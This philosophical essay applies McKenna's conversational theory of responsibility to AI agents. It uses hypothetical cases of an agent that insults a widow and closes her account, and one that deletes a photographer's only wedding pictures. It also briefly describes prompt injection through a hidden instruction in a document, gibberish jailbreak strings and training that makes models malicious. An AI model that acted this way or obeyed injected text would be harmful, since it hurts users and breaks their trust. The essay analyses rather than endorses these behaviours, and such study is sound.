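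McKenna treats neither being responsible nor holding responsible as more basic than the other. Holding someone responsible is supposed to respond to the facts about her, so it can't simply create them. But the relevant fact is the quality of her will, which he thinks depends on her appreciating what regard people expect of one another. People make these expectations known by holding each other responsible, and a person who had never encountered them could not flout them.

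A further argument draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of second-personal reasons, which get their force from somebody's authority to make a demand of you. If you are standing on my foot, the pain is a reason for anyone to want you to move, but my demand that you get off gives you a reason that I am entitled to address to you. As Russell explains, McKenna thinks that a person who could not hold anybody to a demand would lose access to reasons of this kind, and so could not grasp many of the demands that others made on her. Similarly, a person who had no idea how hearers take words could not properly appreciate what she was saying. McKenna thinks the skills of acting responsibly and of holding people responsible come together, as the skills of speaking and understanding do.

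This can look circular, because each side of the explanation depends on the other. In a 2014 reply to Nelkin and Holly Smith, McKenna accepts that whichever side you start from, you eventually have to attend to the other. He likes a colleague's description of this sort of work as "soft-core conceptual geography", as opposed to hard-core analysis. Such work can show that two concepts are connected without showing that either is more basic, but it is less useful for deciding whether they apply to a new kind of agent. Our practices of blame developed among human beings, so with an unfamiliar kind of agent we can't assume that the practices already take account of its characteristics, or that the facts about it will settle the matter without them.

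On the middle position, the victim doesn't decide what an act means, either. A word's meaning depends on how a community uses it, but a particular listener can still mishear it. Similarly, the possibility of disregard may depend on shared expectations, even if a particular host, or a particular Booboo, is mistaken about a particular act.

### What quality of will adds

David Shoemaker has challenged the role that quality of will plays in the theory. One way to put the worry is that freely doing what one knows is wrong already seems enough to make a person blameworthy, so it isn't clear what ill will adds. Perhaps "ill will" is just a name for doing wrong freely and knowingly, and then we would learn nothing new from an act's agent meaning. Shoemaker thought McKenna had the resources to meet the challenge but had not used them.

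In his reply, McKenna distinguishes two ways of caring about morality. Sam has suffered because somebody treated him callously, and Jenny is outraged. She might be outraged that his treatment can be truly described as morally objectionable, or she might be outraged by the suffering and callousness themselves. Philosophers call the first concern with morality de dicto, about whatever falls under the description, and the second concern with morality de re, about the thing described. Knowing that an act is wrong relates a person to the description, but two wrongdoers can both know this and differ in how much the suffering matters to them.

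McKenna's 2019 definition leaves room for such differences, since it includes in quality of will the agent's attitude towards the rightness or wrongness of what she does. Suppose two nurses each promise to cover a sick friend's shift, then stay at home, knowing it's wrong and without being forced to. One is exhausted and feels bad about it, and the other thinks it will be funny to see the friend struggle. Their friend would have reason to answer them quite differently, even if neither explains herself. So quality of will at least helps to settle which reply fits, which is most of what the comparison with conversation needs. The example doesn't show that a person must have ill will to be blameworthy, and someone who shares Shoemaker's worry could say that the nurses differ only in how much blame they deserve.

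McKenna also draws on Shoemaker in reconsidering Finn, the agent willing to harm others for trivial gain. He credits Shoemaker's 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins* with the idea that Finn may be responsible only in the attributability sense. His reason is that her conduct reveals something objectionable about what she stood for.

### Careless acts

A man forgets to collect his partner from hospital after an operation. He wished her no harm and would have gone if he had remembered. If the quality of his will depended only on what he intended, his forgetting would show nothing about it.

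McKenna's early paper covers this sort of case. It counts a person as blameworthy when her action results, in the appropriate way, from either a bad motive or a failure to form a motive that morality expects of her. The man ought to have been concerned enough about his partner to remember. Björnsson's *Due Regard* (2022) describes Strawsonian accounts as understanding responsibility in terms of quality of will "or due regard". "Due regard" suits carelessness better, since you can fail to give someone due regard without intending anything.

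But people also forget things they care about a great deal. The man might be devoted to his partner and have mixed up the days after a run of night shifts. At the *Workshop on Responsibility, Conversation and Communication*, a 2017 meeting in Gothenburg about McKenna's work, Elinor Mason argued that blameworthiness may not require any bad will at all, present or past, conscious or not. She starts from McKenna's point that a responsible agent can understand that others might see a meaning in her act. In some relationships, Mason thinks, the agent should accept the meaning the act appears to have rather than concentrate on denying it. Even if the man could truthfully blame the night shifts, his partner has sat in a corridor for two hours wondering whether she matters to him, and on Mason's view he should say that he let her down.

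Grice noticed something similar in speech. If you ask a philosopher what an unclear passage in his work means, his answer may be more a decision about how people should take it than a memory of what he had in mind. Grice couldn't find a parallel outside language, but the man at the hospital may be one, because he decides to endorse a meaning that his forgetting didn't have at the time.

One might object that this shows only that it would be good of him to apologise. We sometimes admire people for apologising when they weren't at fault, and the admiration would make less sense if they had been. Mason could answer that the relationship requires him to take responsibility, so refusing would be wrong. That seems true, but it would make him to blame for refusing, and not obviously for forgetting. Her argument is strongest for people who share a life, and much weaker for strangers or for a program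 that has no relationship with the person it has let down.

### Wrongdoers who can't see what is wrong

McKenna's condition rules out agents who can't appreciate how others might take what they do. Some philosophers require less. T. M. Scanlon thinks an act's meaning lies in the significance that the agent's reasons have for the people it affects, given their relationship to the agent. If a friend lies to you for his own amusement, what matters is that he was willing to do so, and you may then withdraw some trust and goodwill. In a passage McKenna quotes, Scanlon says that withholding such things is justified because they have become inappropriate, not because it makes the person worse off. Trusting the friend could be inappropriate even if he couldn't understand your complaint.

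Pamela Hieronymi's account of blame leads to a similar conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts her with R. Jay Wallace, who sees blame as an emotional response to ill will. Hieronymi locates the force of blame in judgements of ill will, such as "he did it because he didn't care what happened to me", and she doubts that this force can make blame unfair. Whether such a judgement is true depends on how the agent regarded you, and he may have had no regard for you whether or not he was able to think better of you.

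Matthew Talbert develops this point by comparing two kinds of ignorance. If I injure you because I didn't know that what I was doing would hurt anyone, my ignorance probably excuses me, since the act doesn't show that I disregarded you. But if I knew I would injure you and didn't know that injuring you was wrong, Talbert thinks I am probably still to blame, even if my ignorance isn't my fault. I knew what would happen to you and didn't count it as a reason to stop, and this is what you resent.

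If Robert Harris, the murderer in Watson's example, really could not grasp why anyone should care about the two boys he shot, McKenna's theory seems to make his act less than a move in a moral conversation. On the lower bar, the act has all the meaning it seems to have, because he killed the boys for reasons that gave their lives no weight.

McKenna could reply that something can mean a great deal to a person, as a hailstorm can to a farmer, without anyone having meant anything by it. But Scanlon, Hieronymi and Talbert are talking about agents who act for reasons and treat somebody's interests as unimportant, which a hailstorm doesn't do. They disagree with McKenna about whether you can disregard someone in the relevant way when you couldn't have understood their claim on you. People do say that a psychopath holds others in contempt, which supports the view that you can. But contempt seems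 to involve some idea of the respect one is refusing, and it's hard to see how an agent without that idea could refuse it. McKenna's remark about Finn may offer a partial settlement, in which such an agent's act can be attributable to him and show his victim something true about him, though he isn't accountable for it.

### Four questions about a doubtful agent

One can use the conditions in McKenna's theory to build a list of questions to ask about doubtful agents, though he doesn't give such a list himself.

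McKenna's early account of blameworthiness requires that the motive be the agent's own. Someone acting under hypnosis has a motive, but somebody else put it there. This requirement raises the question of whether an AI system's conduct is its own. McKenna set aside the notion of "own" in that paper to concentrate on what makes a motive bad, so we have to draw on other work to answer the question. It comes first because if the conduct belongs to someone else, the widow who received the refund agent's email should complain to them.

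The comparison with speech raises the question of whether the conduct is an act or only a string of words. A sentence can have an insulting meaning even when nobody uses it to insult anyone, as when a teacher writes it on the board as an example of rudeness. The refund agent's email contains contemptuous words in this sense, whatever produced it. But agent meaning belongs to what someone does in producing words, and philosophers disagree about whether language models mean anything by their sentences. Since McKenna doesn't require an intention to communicate, resolving that dispute might not settle whether deleting a customer's account has agent meaning.

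According to the quality of will thesis, the moral quality of the will with which an agent acts settles whether the agent is morally responsible for the act. We can therefore ask whether an AI's conduct expresses a quality of will. Given the example of the man at the hospital, we should ask about missing regard as well as malice. The answer will also depend on what one thinks a will is, and accounts of this differ.

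The last question is whether the system can understand blame and respond to it. This question comes from McKenna's requirement that an agent appreciate how others could take her acts, and from his claim that being responsible and holding people responsible depend on each other. A language model that has learned from text which apologies usually follow which offences could closely resemble Martin, and one would have to decide whether Martin appreciates anything.

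McKenna's theory connects the questions about will and understanding. He says that the moral quality of an agent's will depends on the agent's appreciation of the regard that others expect, so an agent that could not understand blame at all might have no will of the relevant kind. Someone who concludes that a system's conduct expresses contempt even though the system can't understand a complaint has therefore moved some way from McKenna's view towards those of Scanlon, Hieronymi and Talbert.

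## Whether the conduct is the system's own

When the refund agent told the widow that her story was tiresome and closed her account, at least four things could count as having done it: the trained model, meaning the weights; the character the model presents, say a shop assistant called Robin; the single conversation in which the email came up; and the AI agent as a whole, with its tools and saved notes. These are distinct in ordinary use, since Robin may appear in thousands of conversations on the same afternoon.

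A human clerk has one body, one memory and one character, so people seldom have to work out whose conduct they are judging. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a short forum post, points out that until recently anything that could give reasons was also something we could hold to account. Talk of what "the model wants" therefore assumes a responsible party without anyone checking that one exists. A commenter replies that language models have "no ongoing existence as a coherent thing". That seems too strong, because weights, characters and saved notes all last for a while. But they last for different lengths of time, so it matters which we mean.

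### The model and the characters it plays

The weights are the most stable candidate. If customers of three shops get sneering emails from differently named assistants that all run on the same model, the model is the obvious common cause, and its developer could probably stop the sneering by retraining it. We also learn more about a person from what they do in every setting than from what they did once.

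However, the same weights may console one bereaved customer while insulting another because two shops wrote different instructions. A person can also be kind at home and harsh at work, but she remembers both and may be ashamed of the contrast, whereas the weights keep no record of either conversation.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, gave an early argument against looking for the agent in the model's weights. They described a language model as a simulator that can play any number of characters, and a chatbot as something like an actor improvising a part. In the game of twenty questions, for example, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can play without choosing one, as long as its answers are consistent. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, it will sometimes name a different object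 that fits the same answers. They thought that characters work similarly, with many still possible at any point in a conversation.

Users sometimes coax a chatbot into threats and abuse, which can make it seem to have revealed its true character. Shanahan and colleagues thought this showed only that a model trained on every sort of human writing can play unpleasant characters. They called the model's behavior "role-play all the way down" and denied that the model has an agenda or voice of its own.

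They mainly discussed models that had not yet gone through the feedback phase of training. In a note, they conceded that a chatbot could commit itself to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Many models now routinely write such hidden steps, so the game is weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop the idea for current systems. The article appears on a research blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so the authors are describing their own company's kind of product. On their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is reasonable to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would about those of a character in a novel, even if it is doubtful whether the model has any.

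Marks and colleagues aren't sure that the Assistant explains everything such a system does. They describe a range of views:

- On the "masked shoggoth" view, the model is an alien creature with goals of its own, and it plays the Assistant only because this serves them.
- On the "operating system" view, the model has no goals. It runs the Assistant much as the laws of physics run a person, and whatever goals there are belong to the Assistant.
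- On the "router" view, the model has picked up a simple way of choosing between characters, which may serve an aim that none of the characters has.
- On the "actor" view, a second humanlike character is playing the Assistant, and may or may not play it faithfully.

These views give the widow different grounds for complaint. If the operating system view is right and Robin's email was contemptuous, the contempt was Robin's. If there is a shoggoth, Robin's contempt may be as unreal as Iago's, and the shoggoth's own attitude toward widows could be quite different. In the router case, suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep people typing, and the model learns to switch to a quarrelsome character whenever someone is about to leave. The character might be contemptuous without wanting to keep anyone there. That aim would come from the developer's choice of what to reward, so a user would have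 good reason to complain to the developer.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on these views is thin. When they gave a trained Claude model a request for a poem about cats outside the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if the request came from inside a computer file instead of writing a poem. A model without the later training might do the same. This counts against the view that the model is a creature pursuing its own goals in every setting.

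Another of their tests points the other way. They wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin to choose the model's task, and let the model finish the user's sentence about how the coin landed. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty versions of the test, the model before later training gave the two outcomes roughly even odds on average. So the Assistant's preferences seem to affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp distinction between a neutral model and the character it plays.

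The widow would probably choose the character, since she thinks she is writing to Robin. Robin has a name and a manner, so words such as "rude" and "patient" apply more easily to Robin than to a file of numbers. But characters in stories don't do anything to readers, and Robin closed her account. Shanahan and colleagues noticed this problem. They held that a chatbot does not act for itself, but added that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the system can send emails.

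Another difficulty is that characters are usually played by somebody. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, imagine two people playing Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. The queen snaps at the bard, and if we attribute intolerance to her, we can predict that she will do it again. Yet they don't think there are four minds at the table, because the two players' minds explain the game better. If someone in that game called the bard a fool, the bard's player would have no reason to resent it.

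Keeling and Street argue that conversations with language models are different, because a character arises between the user and the model as each anticipates the other. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, something has mental states if crediting it with them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently and reliably. Keeling and Street compare the character to a glider in the Game of Life, a shape that travels across a grid although each square only switches on or off. They claim that Dennett's view makes it plausible that such characters are real, but they don't claim to have shown that the view is right.

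If they are correct, the widow's letter helped the model produce Robin, the assistant that insulted her. This need not make her responsible for the insult, just as greeting a stranger doesn't make you responsible for a rude answer. The user's contribution matters more when the user has spent two hours goading a chatbot into cruelty.

### One conversation, or an agent with a memory

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the companion who seems to be present throughout a conversation is an illusion. Keeling and Street quote his example of an exchange in which a data centre in Vancouver handles one step, another in Virginia handles the next, and a third in Texas handles the one after that. Only the written record carries over from each step to the next. If he is right, no companion was present throughout the widow's conversation.

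Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each is a virtual thing tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison of a quasi-agent to a website's shopping cart. Different machines around the world may run the cart at different times, but we still think of it as one cart with our things in it.

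Some services complicate this by sending easy messages to one model and hard ones to another. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two ways to count individuals in that case. If an individual is one model running on one conversation, there are two. If it is a thread, a series of such runs in which each takes over the conversation from the last, there is one. Chalmers prefers the second view, while the paper argues for the first.

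This would affect who can answer the widow. Suppose a cheap model wrote the insult and a more capable one handles her complaint. On the thread view, the individual that insulted her can apologise. On the other view, the second model can only say sorry for what its predecessor wrote, like a doctor who has taken over a patient and the notes. Birch makes a similar point about continuity with a doctor and a successor. Keeling and Street reply that the comparison fails when the same model runs both steps, because the second doctor would then be an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and habits.

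Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and largely avoids the interesting question of what we are interacting with. The complaint is partly fair if we want to know whether the widow should feel insulted. Counting the individuals in a conversation doesn't show that any of them could care about her, but it does let us identify which ones to examine.

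The thread is a good candidate for what insulted her, because it dealt only with her and holds the record of their exchange. The main problem is that it may not last. If she writes again the next day and the shop's system starts a new conversation, the new thread will have no record of her. McKenna's model of blame depends on people changing how they normally treat each other, for example by no longer having lunch together, and nobody can do that with a conversation that has ended.

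An AI agent that saves notes can return to its earlier conduct. It might record that it refused the widow's refund, find the note a week later, and reopen the case. The agent also closed the account, which the model could not have done without tools. When a complaint is about something done rather than said, the whole agent is therefore the natural target.

But different people supply the parts of an agent like this. The shop can replace the model and keep the notes, so that the new model reads a first-person account of an insult it never wrote. An employee could edit the notes. Some agents also hand parts of a task to other agents, and it may be unclear where one agent ends and the next begins. Companies survive changes like these, and we blame companies, but they have managers who can answer for what earlier managers did.

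The best candidate for McKenna's purposes seems to be the AI agent, as long as it presents a steady character and has access to a record of its dealings with the person. It can then reply to a complaint about what it did, and the complaint can be about its manner. The weights still help explain why it has that character, much as temperament does in a person. If the shop swaps the model and the character changes, the widow's complaint no longer has a target, even if the emails are still signed Robin.

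### The same sentence with four causes

To see whether excuses work for an AI agent as they do for people, suppose Robin tells the widow, "We don't refund people who lie about a death." The cases below vary only the cause of this reply.

In the first version, the shop's records show an order in the husband's name from last week because his son had used the account. Robin took the order as evidence that the man was alive. If a clerk had made this mistake, we would treat it like Yogi's mistake with the picnic basket, although we might still think that a considerate clerk would have asked before accusing her. So the excuse removes the charge of contempt but leaves a lesser charge of carelessness.

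It is less clear whether a language model can make an honest mistake. Shanahan and colleagues discuss a chatbot that names France as World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. They think this resembles a person stating a falsehood in good faith but arises differently, since the system has no literal beliefs. If so, good faith can't excuse Robin, but Robin can't have acted in bad faith either. Marks and colleagues offer a more forgiving comparison with fiction. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong or may not know better. Someone who thinks of Robin as a character could accept either explanation without finding any malice.

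The excuse is weaker if the records contained no order and the model made it up. Language models do produce confident falsehoods like this. A person who invented evidence against a widow because it sounded plausible, and didn't care whether it was true, would show her very little regard. Whether this also describes Robin fairly depends on whether there was anything Robin failed to care about, which is a question for the accounts of will.

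In the second version, the shop has given Robin hidden instructions to treat every claim about a death as fraud and to say so. The sentence now expresses the shop's attitude towards its customers, and the widow should be angry with the owner first. Among people, though, orders are seldom a complete excuse. A clerk who sends the letter on the boss's orders shows that he would rather insult a widow than argue with the boss.

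The same might be true of Robin if there are cruel instructions Robin would refuse, since complying with this one would then show something about Robin. Developers train models to refuse some requests. If Robin would write anything the shop asked for, the sentence shows no attitude towards widows in particular, but it might show a general readiness to hurt people when told to.

The instructions might also have created the attitude. A shop could write that Robin is a weary assistant who despises liars and sees them everywhere. Those instructions would have helped to make the character who wrote the sentence, so there would have been no milder Robin who gave in to an order. Whether the instructions excuse the contempt then depends on whether we are judging the character or the model. The character's contempt is its own, though the shop is also to blame for it. If we are judging the model, the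 shop's instructions mostly explain the contempt.

In the third version, Robin reads a document while checking the claim, and a stranger has hidden an instruction in it to accuse the customer of lying. A model takes in the shop's instructions, the customer's letter and the document as one long text. Developers train models to give these different weight, but the training sometimes fails. This case seems closest to that of a con man who phones a clerk and pretends to be the manager. If the trick was convincing, the clerk has a good excuse and the con man is to blame, but a clerk who fell for a silly trick was careless.

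Researchers have used optimisation to find strings of near gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. These attacks don't resemble persuasion. Marks and colleagues doubt that the model takes the Assistant to be a character who gives in to gibberish. They think the strings corrupt the portrayal of the Assistant, roughly as getting an author drunk might alter what a character does. From an output produced this way, we learn about a fault in the system and very little about Robin. The analogy is imperfect, because an author may choose to drink but nobody chooses to receive one of these strings.

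In the last version, the widow herself asks for the sentence. She expects a fight with the shop and, to practise, tells a chatbot to write the nastiest reply she could get. The sentence has the same dictionary meaning as before, but she has nothing to resent. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about training. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, whereas a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. They report that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated ways, and that this largely goes away when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

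A request excuses the insult only to the extent that it comes from the person insulted. If the widow's neighbour had asked for the sentence so that he could post it through her door, a chatbot that supplied it would have helped him hurt her, and his request would not excuse that to her. A friend who wrote the note for him would show disregard for the widow even if the friend had no quarrel with her.

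None of this covers cases where the instructions were polite, the records were correct, and the program sampled an unlikely token. The question about acts includes whether sampling a token can count as choosing it.

### Values that somebody else put there

Suppose none of these causes produced the sentence, and training gave Robin a tendency to scorn people who ask for money. Someone could then offer a more general excuse by saying that the values belong to the developer and the system can't help having them.

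Philosophers have argued about a very similar excuse for human beings. Pereboom argues that determinism rules out responsibility, using four cases in which Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (2014) summarises them. In the first, neuroscientists have created Plum and produce his every mental state, moment by moment, with a radio-like device. In the second, they built him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, then left him alone. In the third, Plum is an ordinary man whose home and community trained him to be just as selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world.

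Pereboom designs all four Plums to meet the conditions that defenders of responsibility usually set. Plum acts in character and not from an irresistible desire. He endorses the desire he acts on, responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and can regulate his actions by moral reasons. Pereboom expects us to feel that the first Plum isn't responsible. He finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that the fourth Plum isn't responsible either.

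A "soft-line" reply to the manipulation argument says that manipulation differs in some relevant way from ordinary causes. A "hard-line" reply denies that we can be sure the manipulated Plum isn't responsible. McKenna defends the hard-line reply at length in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). He thinks soft-line replies only postpone the problem, because an opponent can alter the example until the difference disappears.

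McKenna replies by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. The fourth Plum can feel remorse or pride, resents people who wrong him, and grew up as most of us did. We can't assume at the start that he is or isn't responsible, because that is the question in dispute. But if no case differs from its neighbour in any way that matters, we should be just as open-minded about the first Plum. McKenna concludes only that it is not clear that the first Plum lacks responsibility. He doesn't have to show more, since Pereboom is the one offering the argument.

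Pereboom answered that someone with an open mind should be ready to learn from clearer cases, and that the first Plum is a clear case. McKenna accepts that the example should make people somewhat less confident that determinism leaves room for responsibility, but he denies that it settles the question. He offers his own example of Ann as evidence on the other side. As a child, she watched a parent go through a brutal early form of chemotherapy, which convinced her that nobody should squander their life. She didn't choose this influence, but hardly anyone would deny that her values are her own.

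McKenna also thinks we should trust our reactions to people like Ann more than our reactions to Plum and his radio. We learned to use the idea of responsibility in ordinary life, where neuroscientists don't control people, and it is unclear how we would use the idea if they did.

Moore, however, argues that the leading hard-line replies fail, and objects to the weight they put on the agent's own point of view. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) offers a soft-line reply to the first case only. On that view, someone whose every state comes from outside isn't acting intentionally, so we can't draw conclusions from his case about people who are.

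This last distinction is useful for AI systems whether or not it defeats Pereboom's argument. A string of gibberish that forces a system to produce a particular sentence resembles the scientists' radio. Training is more like the second and third cases, because the developer shapes how the system weighs considerations and then leaves it to deal with customers the developer doesn't know. So one can excuse Robin for the forced sentence without excusing Robin for everything that training has produced.

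### A system with no earlier self

When a cult turns a woman against her family, her old friends may say that the real her is still in there. A large part of what was wrong with instilling the new values seems to be that they displaced values she already had. Robin's values didn't displace those of an earlier Robin, and if Shanahan and colleagues are right, the model had no voice of its own before the developer gave it a character.

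McKenna's reply doesn't depend on an earlier self, though. The scientists in the first two cases also created Plum, so he had no previous values to lose. McKenna discusses a related example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which the goddess Diana makes a zygote so that the person who grows from it, Ernie, will one day perform a certain act. McKenna doubts that designing an agent from the start differs much from manipulating one who already exists. He thinks the case for responsibility is stronger with Ernie than with Plum, because Ernie's life is like anyone else's apart from its first moments.

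The absence of an earlier self therefore removes one of the usual reasons for calling instilled values foreign, so it doesn't help excuse the system. An exception arises when a developer retrains a system that already has a settled character. If Robin had been patient with customers for a year and an update made Robin scornful, people who had dealt with the old Robin could say that the scorn was something done to it.

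The hard-line reply is difficult to extend to AI because it depends on the agent's psychological depth. McKenna insists that a defender of the reply should describe the manipulated agent, Plum, in enough detail to give him as much depth as any of us. He warns against letting Plum look like a puppet or a zombie, and he relies on Plum's remorse, mixed feelings and moral development. We can stipulate these things about a man in a thought experiment, but people disagree about whether an AI system has them. Moore's objection is stronger here, because nobody can say with confidence whether the system has a point of view at all.

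Ernie also had a childhood, in which he could test what he had been given against other people. Ann lived by her conviction for years and could have come to reject it. By contrast, if Robin writes a thoughtful criticism of scorn on Monday, the weights behind Robin are usually the same on Tuesday. The notes might carry the criticism forward, and a later Robin might act on it. This would be a modest version of what people do when they make an upbringing their own. Experiments can test whether the values that models display are steady enough for us to speak of models making them their own.

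McKenna's point about unfamiliar cases limits confidence on both sides. AI systems are far from the settings in which we learned to hold people responsible, so a strong feeling that a trained system obviously can't own its values isn't very good evidence, and neither is a feeling that Robin is obviously hateful. The hard-line reply is still right that "its developers made it that way" doesn't excuse Robin without some further fact about what Robin lacks.

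The developer is no less responsible if the values turn out to be Robin's as well. Plum's guilt, if he is guilty, would not clear the scientists. A company that knowingly trained its system to despise people who ask for refunds would show how little it cared about them, and the widow could hold that against the company before making up her mind about Robin.

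## What an output says and what producing it expresses

A man tells a chatbot that his landlord is evicting him on Friday, and the chatbot replies, "I don't care what happens to you." The sentence has a meaning that anyone could work out with a dictionary and some grammar. Someone may or may not have meant it, in the sense of trying to get the man to see that they don't care. Writing it to a man in his position may also show something about the writer, such as a lack of regard for him.

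What a sentence says and what saying it expresses usually match, but they can differ even among people. A mother who tells her grown son she doesn't care about him, hoping to shock him into seeing a doctor, wants him to believe it, but she says it because she does care. A man who mutters the same words in his sleep doesn't mean anything by them, so his wife has little reason to draw conclusions from them.

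What a machine's output says can also differ from what producing it expresses. Suppose a lonely user asks a chatbot whether it cares about her, and it writes, "I don't care what happens to you, because I'm a program and I can't. Your sister might, so please ring her." If chatbots mean anything by their sentences, this one meant what it wrote, but the reply doesn't seem to express any ill will. Now suppose a photographer asks an AI agent to free some space on her computer, and it deletes a folder with the only copies of a couple's wedding pictures. The agent could do this without meaning anything by it, just as McKenna's clerk isn't telling the shop's owner anything by stealing. So arguments about whether language models mean what they write matter more for the man's complaint than for the photographer's.

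### Whether the words mean anything

On the most sceptical view, the man hasn't even received a meaningful sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack them. In one example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she is talking about that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant when she said it.

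Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and different communities use the same ones differently. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. They think the speaker's intention must determine which community's conventions apply.

A common reply is that a model could borrow its meanings from other people, as we do when we talk about Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for borrowing. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat is stuck, her report means whatever the first speaker meant. But a language model learned the word from many people who used it in both senses, so it is hard to say whom it would be borrowing from.

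*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the meaning of a chatbot's outputs to its design. It argues that no chain of earlier speakers connects the model's names to the things named, but that the outputs can still be true or false because of what the designers intended. If designers want a chatbot to write English for English readers, that presumably settles that it is writing English, and the rest of the conversation can usually settle whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment.

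Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think we don't need a special theory, because even human speech can differ from what the speaker has in mind. If you invite a friend for Tuesday when you meant Thursday, you have invited her for Tuesday, and she can fairly complain if you aren't there to let her in. A speaker's intention may determine which sense of an ambiguous word is meant, as Sita's did, but it doesn't replace an unambiguous word with another. The man facing eviction has no such ambiguity to resolve, so he has little reason to doubt that he has read an English sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept in any case that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from these outputs.

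That still leaves the question of whose meaning it is. Philosophers call a thought or sentence's being about something its "intentionality", and they call it derived when it comes from people's interpretation. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the example of a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because we use it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, because the thought already meant something to her, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality.

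If model outputs have only derived intentionality, a language model is something like a library. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend a version of this idea, arguing that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from the human writing the model learned from. They then raise a difficulty about new names for new things. Suppose the photographer's agent creates a folder, names it Larkspur and uses the name in later messages. No human writer had used the name for that folder, so it can't have inherited its reference from one. The photographer might supply the reference when she reads a message, but the agent may already have been using the name in its own notes for a week.

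### Whether a chatbot can tell anyone anything

The chatbot may not have told the man anything, even if the sentence is ordinary English. Telling someone that something is so means making an assertion. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) argues that we should take seriously the claim that chatbots make assertions, but also considers the objections serious.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing things, and those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. A model that has been through only the first phase of training doesn't meet the first condition. Further training for correctness may change this, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still can't be sanctioned. The sanctions they have in mind are fairly mild, and Löhr quotes their account in detail in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility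 Gaps*. Hearers keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn say these systems have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them.

Requiring the loss to be bad for the speaker seems too strong. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still lie to you. Butlin and Viebahn could say that he learned to make assertions in a life where liars had something to lose. But on either reading, whether a chatbot can assert something depends partly on whether a complaint could matter to it. Someone who accepts this can't treat whether chatbots tell us things and whether we could hold them to account for it as separate questions.

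Almotahari (2025) also argues on moral grounds that present models can't assert anything. If a chatbot were a cooperative speaker, we would owe it the same attitude in return, and Almotahari thinks we don't. This conclusion raises a doubt about whether models understand their words. The argument will persuade people who are already sure that they owe a chatbot nothing, but someone who regarded it as a partner in conversation could conclude instead that we do owe it a cooperative attitude.

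Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, starts from the point that people say things because they want to inform, warn or comfort someone. He thinks we should credit a system only with the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs that informing anyone could meet. He compares it to a chess computer, which we can treat as wanting to play chess. A language model, he suggests, wants to play "the chat game", in which a player receives text and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards. On this account, the reply the man received was a bad move in that game rather than an attempt to tell him something.

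### Acting for a reason

Frankish reaches this view by being as generous to the models as he can. He distinguishes deep theories, on which beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour, from shallow theories, on which they are more like character traits, patterns in how a whole system tends to respond. He adopts a shallow theory because a machine is more likely to count as having a mind under it.

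The best-known shallow theory is interpretationism. Dennett's view, which Keeling and Street rely on, is one version, and Donald Davidson developed another. As Lederman and Mahowald define interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. If interpretationism is correct, the new folder name is easy to explain, because the agent could have intended "Larkspur" to refer to the folder.

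To test how well such explanations work, Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married. It said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that an admirer who wanted to see the place should go there. Frankish thinks you could predict these answers only by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. In another trial it said Paris, and he grants that some outputs cannot be interpreted this way. Still, he concludes that language models have many beliefs but only one goal, which makes them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt".

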